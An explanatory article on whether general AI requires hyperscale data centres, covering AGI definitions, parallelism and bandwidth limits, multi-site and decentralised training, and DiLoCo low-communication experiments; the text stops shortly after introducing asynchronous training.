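# Decentralised AGI: whether general intelligence depends on hyperscale data centres

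## The question, and why large models are trained in one place

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches people across most intellectual work. The companies trying to build it train their strongest models in hyperscale data centres, which connect tens of thousands of AI chips or more over very fast internal networks. Decentralised AGI is the idea that general intelligence could instead come from machines in many places, owned by many people. A growing number of start-ups have pursued it since about the start of 2024. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, estimated that the most prominent of them had raised around $145 million, and described their aim as collectively owned, open models that can rival the leading commercial products.

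Whether AGI depends on hyperscale data centres is really four questions, which are easy to run together:

- Must the machines be in one place? This turns on how much data the chips have to exchange during training, and how fast the links between them are.
- Must they have one owner? A company can spread a training run over several distant sites and still control all of it. A group of universities that pools its machines is in a different position, even if the engineering looks similar.
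- Must there be so many of them? Scattering chips over a continent does nothing to reduce the work. Kryś and colleagues stress that newer training methods change how developers can use computing power, without implying that they need less of it.
- Must a finished model run in a data centre? Training produces a set of numbers, the weights, and whoever has them can copy and run the model. Running it, which engineers call inference, makes different demands on hardware from training it.

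A single owner can train a large model in one place on a scale well short of hyperscale. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on a single cluster of 2,048 chips, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024).

### What would count as AGI

Researchers don't agree on a definition of AGI, and the definition they choose affects how much computing hardware AGI seems to need. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) compare an AI system with a well-educated adult. They divide adult cognition into ten equally weighted areas, following a leading theory of human intelligence testing, and they scored GPT-4 at 27% and GPT-5 at 57%. GPT-5 scored zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning from new experience. Those scores date from October 2025 and newer models have since appeared, but the zero is still relevant because lasting memory may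 require a new method, which more chips would not necessarily supply.

OpenAI's 2018 charter instead defines AGI in economic terms, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". (The company's newer principles put less weight on AGI, according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026).) The charter's definition is probably harder to meet, since it includes the specialist know-how that Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately leave out. It also makes inference relevant, because a system able to do most paid work would change the economy only if there were enough chips to run a great many copies at once.

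Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind set a lower bar in *From AGI to ASI*, where AGI means roughly median human performance on most cognitive tasks. They reserve "superintelligence" for a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years. The gap is so wide that superintelligence could need gigantic data centres even if AGI does not. They also note that software can move from one computer to another, so an AI system might run on scattered hardware of different kinds. They make this point only in principle and do not estimate how slow such a system would be.

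All three definitions describe a single system. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), also at Google DeepMind, argue in *Distributional AGI Safety* that general ability might first appear in a network of less capable AI agents that pass each task to whichever agent does it best. On their "patchwork" hypothesis, no single training run would produce AGI, and the parts would not need to be in one building. Each part would still have to be trained, though, and training a capable model is expensive whether or not it later joins a network. The question then is where the components are trained, rather than where the whole system is.

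### One step of training

A large language model consists of layers of arithmetic with billions of adjustable weights. Training sets the weights by repeating one short procedure, perhaps a million times in a large run.

Each step begins with a batch of text, which software has already cut into tokens (words or pieces of words). The model computes a prediction for every next token, and a single number, the loss, measures how wrong the predictions were. A second pass, backwards through the layers, yields the gradient: for each weight, the rate at which a small change in it would raise or lower the loss. An optimiser then moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. In its simplest form the update is

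w_new = w_old − η × g

where g is the gradient and η, the learning rate, is a small number that sets the size of the move. The next batch has to pass through the altered weights, so in ordinary training step 501 cannot begin until step 500 has finished.

A single chip is too slow to train a large model and has too little memory. Meta's paper *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives a computing budget of 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP (a FLOP is one arithmetic operation) for its largest Llama 3 model, Llama 3 405B, which has 405 billion weights. Each chip performed about 400 trillion operations per second, so one chip would have needed some 3,000 years. Training a model of this size also takes about 12,865 gigabytes of memory, according to NVIDIA's technical report *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026), and each of Meta's chips had 80. The weights take up only 810 gigabytes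 of that total, and the rest holds gradients, the optimiser's records and intermediate results.

Many chips therefore share each step, and they must all finish it with the same weights. Suppose N copies of the model each process an equal share of the batch and arrive at gradients g₁ to g_N. The copies exchange these and compute the average,

g = (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_N) / N

and every copy applies the same update, just as if one enormous machine had processed the whole batch. Without the exchange each copy would follow its own gradient, and the copies would drift apart. Researchers have found ways to tolerate some drift in return for far rarer exchanges, and much of the case for scattered training rests on them.

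### Matching the work to the wiring

How engineers divide a model among chips depends heavily on the speed of the links between them. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026), a report from the start-up Pluralis Research, gives rough figures. Chips inside one server exchange hundreds of gigabytes per second, and servers in the same cluster exchange tens. Machines on the public internet exchange tens of megabytes per second, about a thousandth of the speed between servers. Delays differ even more. A message takes a few microseconds within a data centre, while a round trip over the internet takes tens to hundreds of milliseconds.

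Tensor parallelism requires the most communication between chips. It splits the matrix multiplications within a single layer, so that each chip computes only part of the layer's result. The chips must combine these parts before the calculation can continue, and they repeat this for each layer in both the forward and backward passes. Engineers usually confine tensor parallelism to the chips inside one server.

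Pipeline parallelism puts successive blocks of layers on different machines. The machines pass intermediate results forward and gradients back only where one block ends and the next begins. This traffic is light enough for the links between servers. However, some machines sit idle while the pipeline fills at the start of each batch and empties at the end.

In data parallelism, each group of machines runs a full copy of the model on its own share of the batch, and the groups exchange gradients once per step. The volume of data is large, but chips can send much of it while they are still computing, so this exchange can use the slowest and longest links in the cluster. But Avraham and colleagues estimate that, for a model with billions of weights, one such exchange over a home internet connection would take tens of minutes, while a training step in a data centre takes under a second.

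Expert parallelism applies only to mixture-of-experts models. Many layers of these models contain a large set of sub-networks called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. DeepSeek-V3 uses about 37 billion of its 671 billion weights on any one token. Because the experts sit on different chips, each token's data travels to its chosen experts and back at every such layer. In models of this design, the traffic can take up to 60% of training time unless engineers optimise it, according to *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core*. It should run on the fastest links available, but large models have too many experts to fit in one server.

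DeepSeek had to design its model around the speed of its network links. NVIDIA had slowed down the H800 chips DeepSeek used to comply with export rules, cutting the links inside each server from 900 to 400 gigabytes per second. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), the company's account of the hardware, gives usable speeds of about 160 gigabytes per second in each direction inside a server and 40 between servers. DeepSeek's engineers dropped tensor parallelism from training. They also spread the experts over eight servers and restricted the router so that it sent each token to at most four of those servers. People who train over the internet face the same kind of problem with far worse links.

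Newer hardware has raised all these speeds within the data centre but kept the gap between them. In NVIDIA's 2026 specifications for its Vera Rubin system, each chip exchanges 3 terabytes per second with the other 71 chips in its rack and 0.45 terabytes per second with the network outside the rack.

### What lockstep costs

Llama 3 405B is an older model, but Meta documented its training unusually well. At full size, the run used 16,384 chips. The eight chips in each server split each layer between them, sixteen of these servers formed a pipeline, and 128 pipelines worked as parallel copies of the model (8 × 16 × 128 = 16,384). Each copy processed sixteen passages of 8,192 tokens per step, for a total of nearly 17 million tokens across all copies. At the speed Meta reports, each step took roughly six seconds of computing, after which all 128 copies had to exchange gradients before any could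 continue.

In a system this tightly coupled, one failed chip can force the whole job to restart, and one slow chip can hold back thousands of others. Over 54 days Meta recorded 466 interruptions, 419 of them unexpected, or about one unplanned stop every three hours. Confirmed or suspected hardware faults caused about 78% of the unexpected interruptions. The chips still spent more than 90% of the time on useful training, because automatic systems found the faults and restarted the job. Significant work by staff was needed only three times.

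That remedy works less well as clusters grow. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, describe Meta's experience at about six times the scale. With 100,000 chips, something failed every 18 minutes and a full restart took up to 10, which left 8 minutes in 18, or 44%, for training. They let the healthy copies of the model keep training while the broken one recovered, which raised the useful share to 80%. So even in a cluster with one owner, one type of job and a purpose-built network, there was reason to synchronise the chips less tightly.

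The same cluster had also outgrown a single building. Messages between buildings took about 30 times as long as messages within a rack, so Meta's engineers kept each copy of the model inside one building and exchanged only gradients between buildings. "One place" had by then come to mean a group of neighbouring buildings, though these were still connected by a purpose-built network rather than the public internet.

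Training outside a data centre raises problems besides speed. Avraham and colleagues point out that the usual methods also assume identical chips and a stable pool of machines under one operator, who can replace a faulty chip with a spare. Volunteers' machines come and go without warning. *Democratizing LLM Training with the Edge* (Luo, Cai and colleagues, 2026), a position paper from a mostly university-based group, describes what happens when institutions try to pool their hardware. One site might offer a pair of ageing data-centre chips and another a single gaming card. Their software versions conflict, and campus firewalls block incoming connections. If every machine gets the same amount of work, the faster ones have to wait for the slowest.

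### Many sites or many owners

Policy papers often use "distributed" and "decentralised" interchangeably. Kryś and colleagues proposed in July 2025 to separate them. They define distributed training as a run that one central body coordinates across several distant sites. "Multi-site training" is a clearer name, since every large model now trains on many chips and is in that sense distributed. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 and Google trained Gemini 1.5 across multiple sites, although neither company has published the distances involved. The main motive is electricity. The largest runs already drew well over 100 megawatts by July 2025, and several medium-sized supplies can be easier to find than one huge one. Multi-site training makes a run less dependent on a single location without changing who owns the model. If anything, it helps the largest companies grow further.

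Kryś and colleagues define decentralised training as training that uses machines contributed by a community and has no central coordinating body. They distinguish algorithmic centralisation, where all copies of the model synchronise through a single server, from operational centralisation, where an organisation assigns the work and monitors the machines. They judged that no training protocol had yet avoided both, and their slides presenting the paper mark the absence of a central coordinator as "to be achieved". Yet in their own diagram they class INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-weight model from the start-up Prime Intellect, as decentralised training because of its many contributors and locations.

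Under the looser usage, training is decentralised when the machines belong to many independent parties. This definition is more practical because it fits existing projects, but it leaves open who controls the training. In the system that Luo and colleagues built, for example, several universities train on their own machines, but one cloud server holds the authoritative copy of the weights and every participant has to go through it.

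## What calculation says about training over slow links

The time that machines need to exchange results depends on only a few quantities, so simple arithmetic can rule out some kinds of distributed training and show what would have to change in others. It can't show that a system will work, because it usually leaves out unreliable machines and faulty software, and it gives little idea of how much a shortcut will harm the finished model.

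### A large model on a home connection

A worked example in Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) shows how badly the plainest method would do. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, imagined training a model like DeepSeek-V3 on machines with ordinary home connections, which upload about 60 megabits per second. Each machine holds all 671 billion weights, and after every step the machines average their gradients as 32-bit numbers. Over the whole run, these exchanges take

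T = (D / B) × (2 × P × q / R)

where D is the number of training tokens, B the number of tokens in each batch, P the number of weights, q the number of bits per value and R the speed of the link in bits per second.

Training on 14.8 trillion tokens in batches of 63 million takes about 235,000 updates. Each update requires sending 2 × 671 billion × 32 bits, which takes about 8 days at 60 megabits per second, so all the updates would take about 5,000 years. *Decentralized Training Looms* (Long, 2024), which makes the case for the technology and comes from Pluralis Research, assumed a faster 200 megabits per second between homes. At that speed, the updates would still take about 1,600 years.

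The factor of 2 arises because each machine has to send its gradients and then receive the average. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024) prove in *Data movement limits to frontier model training* that the machines can't avoid this on their own. Averaging one number over N machines takes at least 2 × (N − 1) messages: N − 1 to combine the contributions and N − 1 to send back the result.

Epoch AI also calculated that if each exchange can take no more than ten minutes, the largest possible model has about 600 million weights, roughly a thousandth as many as DeepSeek-V3. Even ten minutes is slow, since 235,000 exchanges at that pace would take four and a half years.

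Participants can't do much about the speed of their connections, but they can send less. They can exchange results less often, as in a method called DiLoCo, where each machine takes up to 500 steps on its own before the copies are combined. They can round each value to fewer bits. They can also send only some of the values, such as the largest ones, and keep the rest for a later round. Applied one after another to the example, these savings have a dramatic effect:

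| Change | Saving | Time spent on exchanges |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 5,300 years |
| Exchange every 500 steps | 500-fold | 11 years |
| Send 4-bit instead of 32-bit values | 8-fold | 16 months |
| Send a quarter of the values | 4-fold | 4 months |

The last line is a best case. A machine that sends a quarter of its values must also send their positions, which uses up some of the saving. Epoch AI notes that developers have yet to test many of these techniques at scale or together. One combination it cites, a refined DiLoCo with 4-bit values, cuts the data sent by a factor of about 100, rather than 16,000. Each machine would still need well over a thousand gigabytes of memory just to hold the weights.

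Splitting training across groups of machines also lowers the model's quality. Epoch AI calculates from published DiLoCo experiments that going from one group to eight does as much harm as cutting the computing budget by a factor of 1.5. If every further eightfold increase did the same harm, 10,000 groups would need about six times the computing of an ordinary run to reach the same quality, but this extrapolates very far from a result for eight groups.

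Epoch AI then applied the same savings to INTELLECT-1, Prime Intellect's 10-billion-weight model. Its contributors trained for about 38 minutes at a time, then spent 7 minutes exchanging 8-bit values. If they sent only a quarter of the values, at 4 bits each, a model eight times as large could complete its exchange in the same 7 minutes. Training data normally grows in proportion to model size, so training this model would take 64 times as much computation. Epoch AI says the model could double in size again if the machines sent data while they computed.

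Multiplying these two gains overstates the result. As Epoch AI explains in a footnote, a larger model would come with a larger pool of machines, which would finish each stretch of local training sooner, leaving less time to run the exchange in the background. Correcting both steps for this gives a model about nine times as large as INTELLECT-1, instead of sixteen, and a run of about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. This is roughly a hundredth of the largest known training run, xAI's Grok 4, which Epoch AI puts at about 5 × 10²⁶. Longer stretches of local training would allow a larger run but would reduce quality somewhat further. Epoch AI's broader conclusion, that bandwidth is unlikely to cap decentralised training soon, seems reasonable for models well above the size of today's decentralised ones, but is less secure for frontier models.

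### The square-cube relation

The calculations so far assume that every participant holds the whole model. Pipeline parallelism divides the layers among the machines, and as models grow, the computation each machine does grows faster than the data it must send. *SWARM Parallelism* (Ryabinin, Dettmers and colleagues, 2023) calls this the square-cube law, after the principle that an object's volume grows faster than its surface area.

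Take a machine that holds a single square grid of weights, 1,000 by 1,000. Each token reaches it as a list of 1,000 numbers. The machine performs a million multiplications and passes on 1,000 new numbers, so it does 1,000 multiplications for every number it sends. Now double the width of the model. The machine performs four million multiplications per token and sends 2,000 numbers, or 2,000 multiplications for each. Computing has quadrupled while traffic has only doubled, and the same chip can manage with a link half as fast for the amount of work it does. (The cube appears when the number of tokens grows with the width as well: computing then rises as n³ and traffic as n².)

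Real language models follow this pattern only in part, because some of the work in their attention layers, which relate the tokens of a passage to one another, grows no faster than the traffic. Ryabinin and colleagues measured the effect by spreading twelve layers across twelve servers, each with one V100 chip, and limiting the links to 500 megabits per second. The chips were busy 18% of the time with a small model, 32% with a model 4,096 numbers wide, and 82% with one as wide as GPT-3, at 12,288. Delay reduced all three figures. With a round trip of 100 milliseconds, about the delay between continents, chip use fell to 3% for the small model and 60% for the widest.

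The law concerns the width of a model's layers. Adding layers and spreading them over more machines doesn't help, because each machine still does the same amount of computation for every number it sends. Putting more layers on each machine helps, as Long points out, but each machine then needs more memory.

Faster chips, by contrast, spend a larger share of their time waiting on slow links. The V100 dates from 2017, and an H100 does arithmetic about eight times as fast, according to the specifications that Erdil and Schneider-Joseph list. If H100s replaced the V100s in the GPT-3-sized test and the links stayed the same, computing time would fall to about an eighth but waiting time would not change, so the chips would be busy less than 40% of the time. A network of modern chips therefore needs either much wider models or better connections to get the benefit that Ryabinin and colleagues measured.

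Pipeline traffic is also only part of the total. Machines that hold copies of the same layers still have to average their gradients, and that traffic grows with the number of weights, as in the home-connection example.

### Limits inside the data centre

Moving data eventually slows training in a single building too. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph used a mathematical model of a very large cluster to estimate how big a training run could get, within three months, before the chips lost too much time moving data. For H100 chips in servers of eight, their estimate was about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, some 40 times the size of the Grok 4 run. Beyond that size, each chip's useful output falls below 80% of what a single chip can sustain. Larger runs are still possible, but they waste a growing share of the hardware's capacity.

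The limit arises because training steps must run one after another. A larger model needs more training text, about 20 tokens per weight under the rule that Erdil and Schneider-Joseph use. Developers can process the extra tokens in bigger batches, but the benefit fades beyond what researchers call the critical batch size. Each batch is used to estimate which way to move the weights, and once that estimate is precise, more tokens add little. The larger model therefore needs more steps. To fit them into three months, the developer must finish each step faster by dividing it among more chips. Each chip then gets a smaller piece of every matrix, and by the square-cube relation, smaller pieces need more data movement per calculation.

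A harder barrier lies beyond this, which Erdil and Schneider-Joseph call the latency wall. Epoch AI's companion article, *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*, calculates it for a model with 400 trillion weights, trained on 8,000 trillion tokens in batches of 4 million. Training takes two billion steps, so finishing in three months allows about 4 milliseconds per step. If the model has 120 layers, each step includes 480 matrix multiplications that must happen one after another. Each multiplication takes 9 microseconds, mostly because of unavoidable delay in the chips and the network, so together they take 4.3 milliseconds. That uses up all the time available for the step, and adding chips can't reduce it. Training runs reach this limit at around 2 × 10³¹ FLOP.

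Both thresholds are very sensitive to the assumptions. In the simplified formula behind them, the largest run grows with the square of the batch size and with the square of the training time. Training for nine months instead of three would raise the limit about ninefold. The batch size matters more, because researchers know so little about how far it can grow. According to *OpenGNS* (2026), they even define the critical batch size differently, with some placing it where half the benefit of a larger batch is lost and others where training needs 20% more computation than it ideally would.

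*Data movement limits to frontier model training* estimates that efficiency falls beyond 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, but this threshold depends on the critical batch size. When Epoch AI used a newer estimate of that size, the threshold rose to about 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP. A more generous rule, from a DeepSeek paper, raised it to 3 × 10³³, which Erdil and Schneider-Joseph consider rather optimistic. They also found that systems with fast links between servers, already on sale in 2024, could raise the limit about a hundredfold. The original figure is best read as a cautious estimate for one generation of equipment. Cost may limit training before efficiency does, since a run of 10³⁰ FLOP would have cost over a trillion dollars at the rental prices of September 2024.

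The estimate applies to chips on data-centre networks that exchange results at every step. It doesn't cover methods such as DiLoCo that relax this requirement, so it provides little evidence about how distance affects training.

### Ten gigawatts over 23 sites

A company that wants to spread a training run over distant sites can lay its own cables, which greatly changes the calculations. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* sets out a design for a run that draws 10 gigawatts, more than the largest power plant in the United States can supply. The design has 23 sites, although the subtitle gives the number as a dozen. Each site is near a gas-fired plant in the eastern half of the country with 300 to 800 megawatts of spare capacity, and a 4,800-kilometre ring of optical fibre connects them.

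The sites would hold about 3.7 million chips, which could perform 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 100 days. That is enough to train a model with 72 trillion weights, 4 trillion of them used for each token, on 2,000 trillion tokens. The sites would use ordinary data parallelism, exchanging gradients at every step. The only shortcut they would take from the home-connection example is the use of 16-bit values.

With batches of 1.1 billion tokens, the run needs 1.8 million steps and has about 4.8 seconds for each. Epoch AI wanted each exchange of gradients to take less than a quarter of a second, so that it would add at most 5% to the training time. Light in fibre covers a kilometre in 5 microseconds and the whole ring in 24 milliseconds. The gradients amount to about 1.15 petabits (a petabit is a million gigabits), and links of 6 petabits per second would carry them in about 190 milliseconds, for a total of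 around 220 milliseconds. Such a link is a hundred million times as fast as the home connection and 30 times as fast as MAREA, a large transatlantic cable. Over a 10-gigabit business internet connection, the same exchange would take 32 hours.

Epoch AI estimates that the network would cost $410 million, including $290 million for laying the fibre and $120 million for switches. The buildings would cost about $90 billion and the servers another $150 billion, so even if the fibre cost several times as much as estimated, it would hardly affect the decision.

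The weakest assumption is again the batch size. Epoch AI extrapolated a published trend to get 1.1 billion tokens, whereas DeepSeek-V3's largest batches were 63 million. If batches could be no larger than 63 million tokens, the run would need 32 million steps of 0.27 seconds each, and a 220-millisecond exchange at each step would nearly double the training time unless the sites could send data while computing. More fibre would shorten most of that delay, but not the 24 milliseconds of light travel time. Epoch AI also assumes that engineers have already solved the problem of coordinating the chips within each site, which is a large assumption because the run exceeds the 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP at which Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expected efficiency to fall.

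Distance itself seems to be a minor obstacle. Epoch AI's earlier study, *Can AI scaling continue through 2030*, considered an 11,000-kilometre loop on which each exchange would lose 110 milliseconds to delay. If delay were the only limit, a 300-day run with batches of 60 million tokens could still reach about 6 × 10³¹ FLOP. NVIDIA has tested long-distance training at a much smaller scale, using a 340-billion-weight model and two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart.

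For a company rich enough to lay private cables, then, the machines probably don't have to be in one place.

Epoch AI nevertheless expects companies to build individual sites of several gigawatts before they spread training runs this widely. Long links add points of failure and make it harder to schedule work and save progress. Cables that cross state lines need permits from many authorities, and each site has to find its own builders. A single site is also less risky if training methods change, because any method that works over long distances will work in one building, but the reverse isn't true.

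The difficulty of getting enough electricity, however, favours splitting training across sites. Utilities hesitate to commit several gigawatts to one customer who might go bankrupt, and requests to connect more than 200 megawatts to the American grid take over 55 months to process. Epoch AI therefore thinks companies will turn to linked sites mainly when they need more than 10 gigawatts or can't find enough power in one place.

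Construction plans fit this forecast so far. Crusoe has said that its 1.8-gigawatt site in Wyoming could grow to 10 gigawatts. Lee (2025) estimates in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin should be able to complete more than 225 training runs the size of GPT-4's every month by the end of 2027. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so this one site could supply about 1.4 × 10²⁸ FLOP in three months, over a quarter of the 23-site run. Microsoft is also preparing to train across regions by linking its large sites.

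## Controlled experiments on training with little communication

Anyone without private fibre has to exchange results less often, so the copies of the model diverge between exchanges. To measure how much this harms the finished model, researchers train the same model on the same amount of text with frequent and infrequent exchanges, then compare the two versions. Some of the most thorough experiments come from Google, which owned all the machines it used, so they isolate the effect of communicating less from the difficulties of using strangers' equipment.

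### How DiLoCo works

Since at least 1993, researchers have studied training in which machines work separately and combine their results from time to time. This approach became common in federated learning, which trains a shared model on data that stays on people's own devices. In 2023, Arthur Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind adapted it to language models as DiLoCo (short for Distributed Low-Communication).

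Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, set out the method. One round with M copies of the model goes as follows:

1. All copies start from the same weights, θ_old.
2. Each copy takes H ordinary training steps on its own share of the text, without contacting the others. The optimiser for these inner steps is usually AdamW, which keeps running records of past gradients. Those records stay on the machine.
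3. Each copy works out how far its weights have moved, Δₘ = θ_old − θₘ. This change is the pseudo-gradient.
4. The copies exchange their pseudo-gradients and compute the average, Δ = (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ_M) / M.
5. A second, outer optimiser treats the average as if it were a gradient and updates the starting weights.
6. Every copy adopts the result, θ_new, and the next round begins.

The outer optimiser normally uses Nesterov momentum, which keeps a decaying total, v, of the changes from earlier rounds. In its common form the update is

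v_new = μ × v_old + Δ

θ_new = θ_old − η × (Δ + μ × v_new)

where η is the outer learning rate and μ, usually 0.9, sets how slowly old changes fade.

In a simple example, two copies of a model with a single weight both start at 1.00. After 30 local steps, copy A has moved the weight to 0.90 and copy B has moved it to 0.80. The pseudo-gradients are 0.10 and 0.20, and their average is 0.15. Plain averaging would set the weight to 0.85. The first round has no earlier momentum, so v is also 0.15. With η at 0.6, the outer step is 0.6 × (0.15 + 0.9 × 0.15) = 0.171, and both copies restart from 0.829. Each machine has sent one number for 30 steps of training, whereas ordinary data parallelism would have required 30.

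Momentum makes more difference in later rounds. If the copies move the same distance in opposite directions in round two, their average change is zero, but v is still 0.9 × 0.15 = 0.135, and the outer step moves the weight down by another 0.073. Momentum therefore keeps the weight moving in the direction of earlier updates even when the copies' current changes cancel out.

No complete theory explains why DiLoCo works, so the case for it rests on experiments. Charles and colleagues point out that the averaged pseudo-gradient generally isn't the gradient of any function, so the usual mathematics of optimisation doesn't directly apply.

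### Sending the model in pieces

Ordinary DiLoCo leaves the network idle for most of a round and then sends every weight at once. Total traffic falls by a factor of H, but the chips still have to wait if the connection can't carry the burst quickly enough. Streaming DiLoCo, which Douillard and colleagues introduced in 2025, spreads the traffic out. It divides the weights into fragments that synchronise in turn, as Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026) describe in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*. In a model with six layers, layers 1 and 4 might form one fragment, layers 2 and 5 another, and layers 3 and 6 the last. If H is 30, the copies could exchange these fragments at steps 10, 20 and 30 and then start again. Each weight still travels once every 30 steps, but each burst is about a third of the size.

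The copies also keep training while a fragment is in transit and apply the merged version a few steps later, when it is slightly out of date. Short delays hardly affect quality, and training no longer pauses for the transfer.

Streaming DiLoCo also rounds each value in the pseudo-gradient to 4 bits. Douillard, Rush and colleagues later tested coarser rounding on a model with 2 billion weights. Using 4-bit values instead of 16-bit ones raised the model's loss by only 0.09%. The loss rose by 32% at 2 bits and by 83% at 1 bit, and the model trained with 2-bit values could barely answer questions about images. Simple rounding therefore seems to work only down to about 4 bits. Cleverer compression might do better, and methods such as SparseLoCo reduce traffic by sending only some of the values.

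Even with rare exchanges, very large models need fast connections. Charles and colleagues simulated a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion weights and training steps of 20 seconds. For the chips to spend half their time computing, ordinary data parallelism would need a link of about 324 gigabits per second. DiLoCo with an exchange every 300 steps would need only 1.7 gigabits per second, but that is still 28 times the speed of the home upload connection in Epoch AI's example.

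### Do larger models suffer more?

Early tests of DiLoCo used models of up to about a billion weights. If the harm from infrequent exchanges grew with model size, the method would be useless for frontier training. Charles and colleagues therefore trained models of seven sizes, from 35 million to 2.4 billion weights, with one, two, four and eight copies exchanging every 30 steps. At each size they gave every method the same amount of text, about 20 tokens per weight. They also searched separately for each method's best learning rates and batch size, because settings that suit one method can easily make another look bad. They then trained models with 4 billion and 10 billion weights, using settings predicted from the trends in the smaller models.

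The table gives the loss on text that the models had not seen in training. Lower is better.

| Weights | Ordinary data parallelism | DiLoCo, 1 copy | 2 copies | 4 copies | 8 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | 3.485 | 3.482 | 3.508 | 3.554 | 3.621 |
| 335 million | 2.784 | 2.777 | 2.788 | 2.808 | 2.841 |
| 2.4 billion | 2.326 | 2.317 | 2.323 | 2.332 | 2.351 |
| 4 billion | 2.224 | 2.219 | 2.220 | 2.230 | – |
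| 10 billion | 2.090 | 2.086 | 2.086 | 2.096 | – |

DiLoCo compared better with ordinary training as models grew. With eight copies, its loss was 3.9% higher than that of ordinary training at 35 million weights but only 1.1% higher at 2.4 billion. With two copies, DiLoCo did slightly better than ordinary training from 2.4 billion weights upwards. It also cut total communication more than 100-fold in the two largest models. The reduction was greater than 30-fold because DiLoCo worked best with larger batches, so it took fewer steps to train on the same text.

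DiLoCo with one copy beat ordinary training at every size, even though there were no other copies to communicate with. It differs from ordinary training only in the outer step with momentum every 30 steps, so that step, rather than reduced communication, must explain the improvement. A company with a single data centre could add it too. Comparing one copy with several is a fairer way to measure how much separation harms the model. At 2.4 billion weights, the loss rises steadily from 2.317 with one copy to 2.351 with eight.

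The results for the largest models are also a little less encouraging than the trend in smaller ones. With four copies, the gap between DiLoCo and ordinary training shrank from 2% at 35 million weights to 0.3% at 2.4 billion. It then stayed at 0.3% for the two larger models, possibly because their settings were predicted instead of tuned. Charles and colleagues did not train either of these models with eight copies.

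Exchanging less often than every 30 steps had a modest effect. In tests of intervals from 1 step to 300, longer intervals gave somewhat higher losses, except that an interval of 1 did worst of all. The increase was smaller for larger models. This is encouraging for training over slow links, because the largest models have the most data to send and can apparently be trained with the longest intervals between exchanges.

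Developers often train a model on far more than 20 tokens per weight, because a small model with extra training is cheaper to run than a large one. Charles and colleagues repeated some of their tests with 4 and 16 times as much text, using up to four copies of the model. The methods' relative performance hardly changed, even though the researchers did not readjust the settings.

The study is less informative about speed. Its training times come from an idealised calculation in which even the slowest connection carries 10 gigabits per second, more than 150 times as much as a home connection.

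### The cost of adding copies

A percentage change in loss is easier to interpret when converted into computing power. Based on the results of Charles and colleagues, Epoch AI estimates that eight copies need about 1.5 times as much computation as one to reach the same loss.

The published numbers allow a rough check of Epoch AI's figure. On the curve that Charles and colleagues fitted for a single copy, loss falls in proportion to N^−0.096, where N is the number of weights. Total computation grows with N², because a larger model also trains on more text. By this estimate, cancelling the rise in loss from using eight copies instead of one would take about 1.6 times the computation at 335 million weights, 1.5 times at 550 million, 1.4 times at 1.3 billion and 1.35 times at 2.4 billion. Epoch AI's figure is about right for the middle of the range and slightly overstates the penalty for the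 largest models with eight copies.

Epoch AI's sixfold figure for 10,000 copies, which it calls naive, is much weaker. Charles and colleagues fitted a combined formula to all their results, with loss proportional to N^−0.0985 × M^0.0116, which leads to a factor of about 9. But that formula assumes that extra copies raise the loss by the same proportion at every model size, and the measured increase shrinks as models grow. The true factor could be well below 6 for a very large model. It could also be far above 9, since results for eight copies can't reveal a problem that appears only at a thousand.

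One such problem already appears in the batch sizes. The copies share each batch, and Charles and colleagues found that the best total batch size grew only with about the cube root of the number of copies. Extending their formula from 8 copies to 10,000 makes the batch 11 times as large, but 1,250 times as many copies share it. Each copy would get less than a hundredth as much text per step, which may be too little to use a modern chip fully. Larger batches would fix that but reduce the model's quality somewhat further.

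Another difficulty is that the copies learn different things. Douillard, Rush and colleagues found that pseudo-gradients from different copies are nearly at right angles to one another. If one person walks a kilometre east and another a kilometre north, their average position is only 0.71 kilometres from the start. Similarly, the average of M pseudo-gradients of equal length, all at right angles, is shorter than each of them by a factor of √M. With 16 copies the average is a quarter of the length, and with 10,000 it would be a hundredth, so the outer step would shrink unless somebody retuned it.

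Their remedy, radial-directional averaging, averages the lengths and directions separately, then multiplies the two. They tested it on a model with 2 billion weights, applying it to everything except the embedding (the table that turns tokens into numbers). With eight copies, it raised the average score from 54.1% to 54.4% on text questions and from 34.2% to 37.6% on image questions. With 16 copies, the gains were larger, from 52.7% to 54.5% and from 28.2% to 33.6%. Under the original averaging rule, both scores were lower with 16 copies than with eight, which is a reason to distrust any formula that extends smoothly to 10,000 copies.

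In the same paper, models trained with the improved averaging scored about the same overall with two, four and eight copies, but with 16 copies the average score on image questions dropped by about 3 to 4 points. Douillard, Rush and colleagues expect larger models and longer training to reduce this loss. They have some evidence for this, since with eight copies the 2-billion-weight model was slightly behind ordinary training after 26 billion tokens but slightly ahead after 1.3 trillion.

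The penalty for splitting training across a handful of large sites is small and unlikely to decide whether someone trains this way. These experiments don't provide a reliable estimate of the penalty for thousands of separate machines, each with its own copy of the model.

### Training without waiting

DiLoCo reduces how often the copies synchronise, but if one copy is slow or has failed at the end of a round, all the others still have to wait. According to the conference slides for *Di-PS* (2026), a system for training across clusters, each cluster usually holds its own replica of the outer optimiser, and they all synchronise together.

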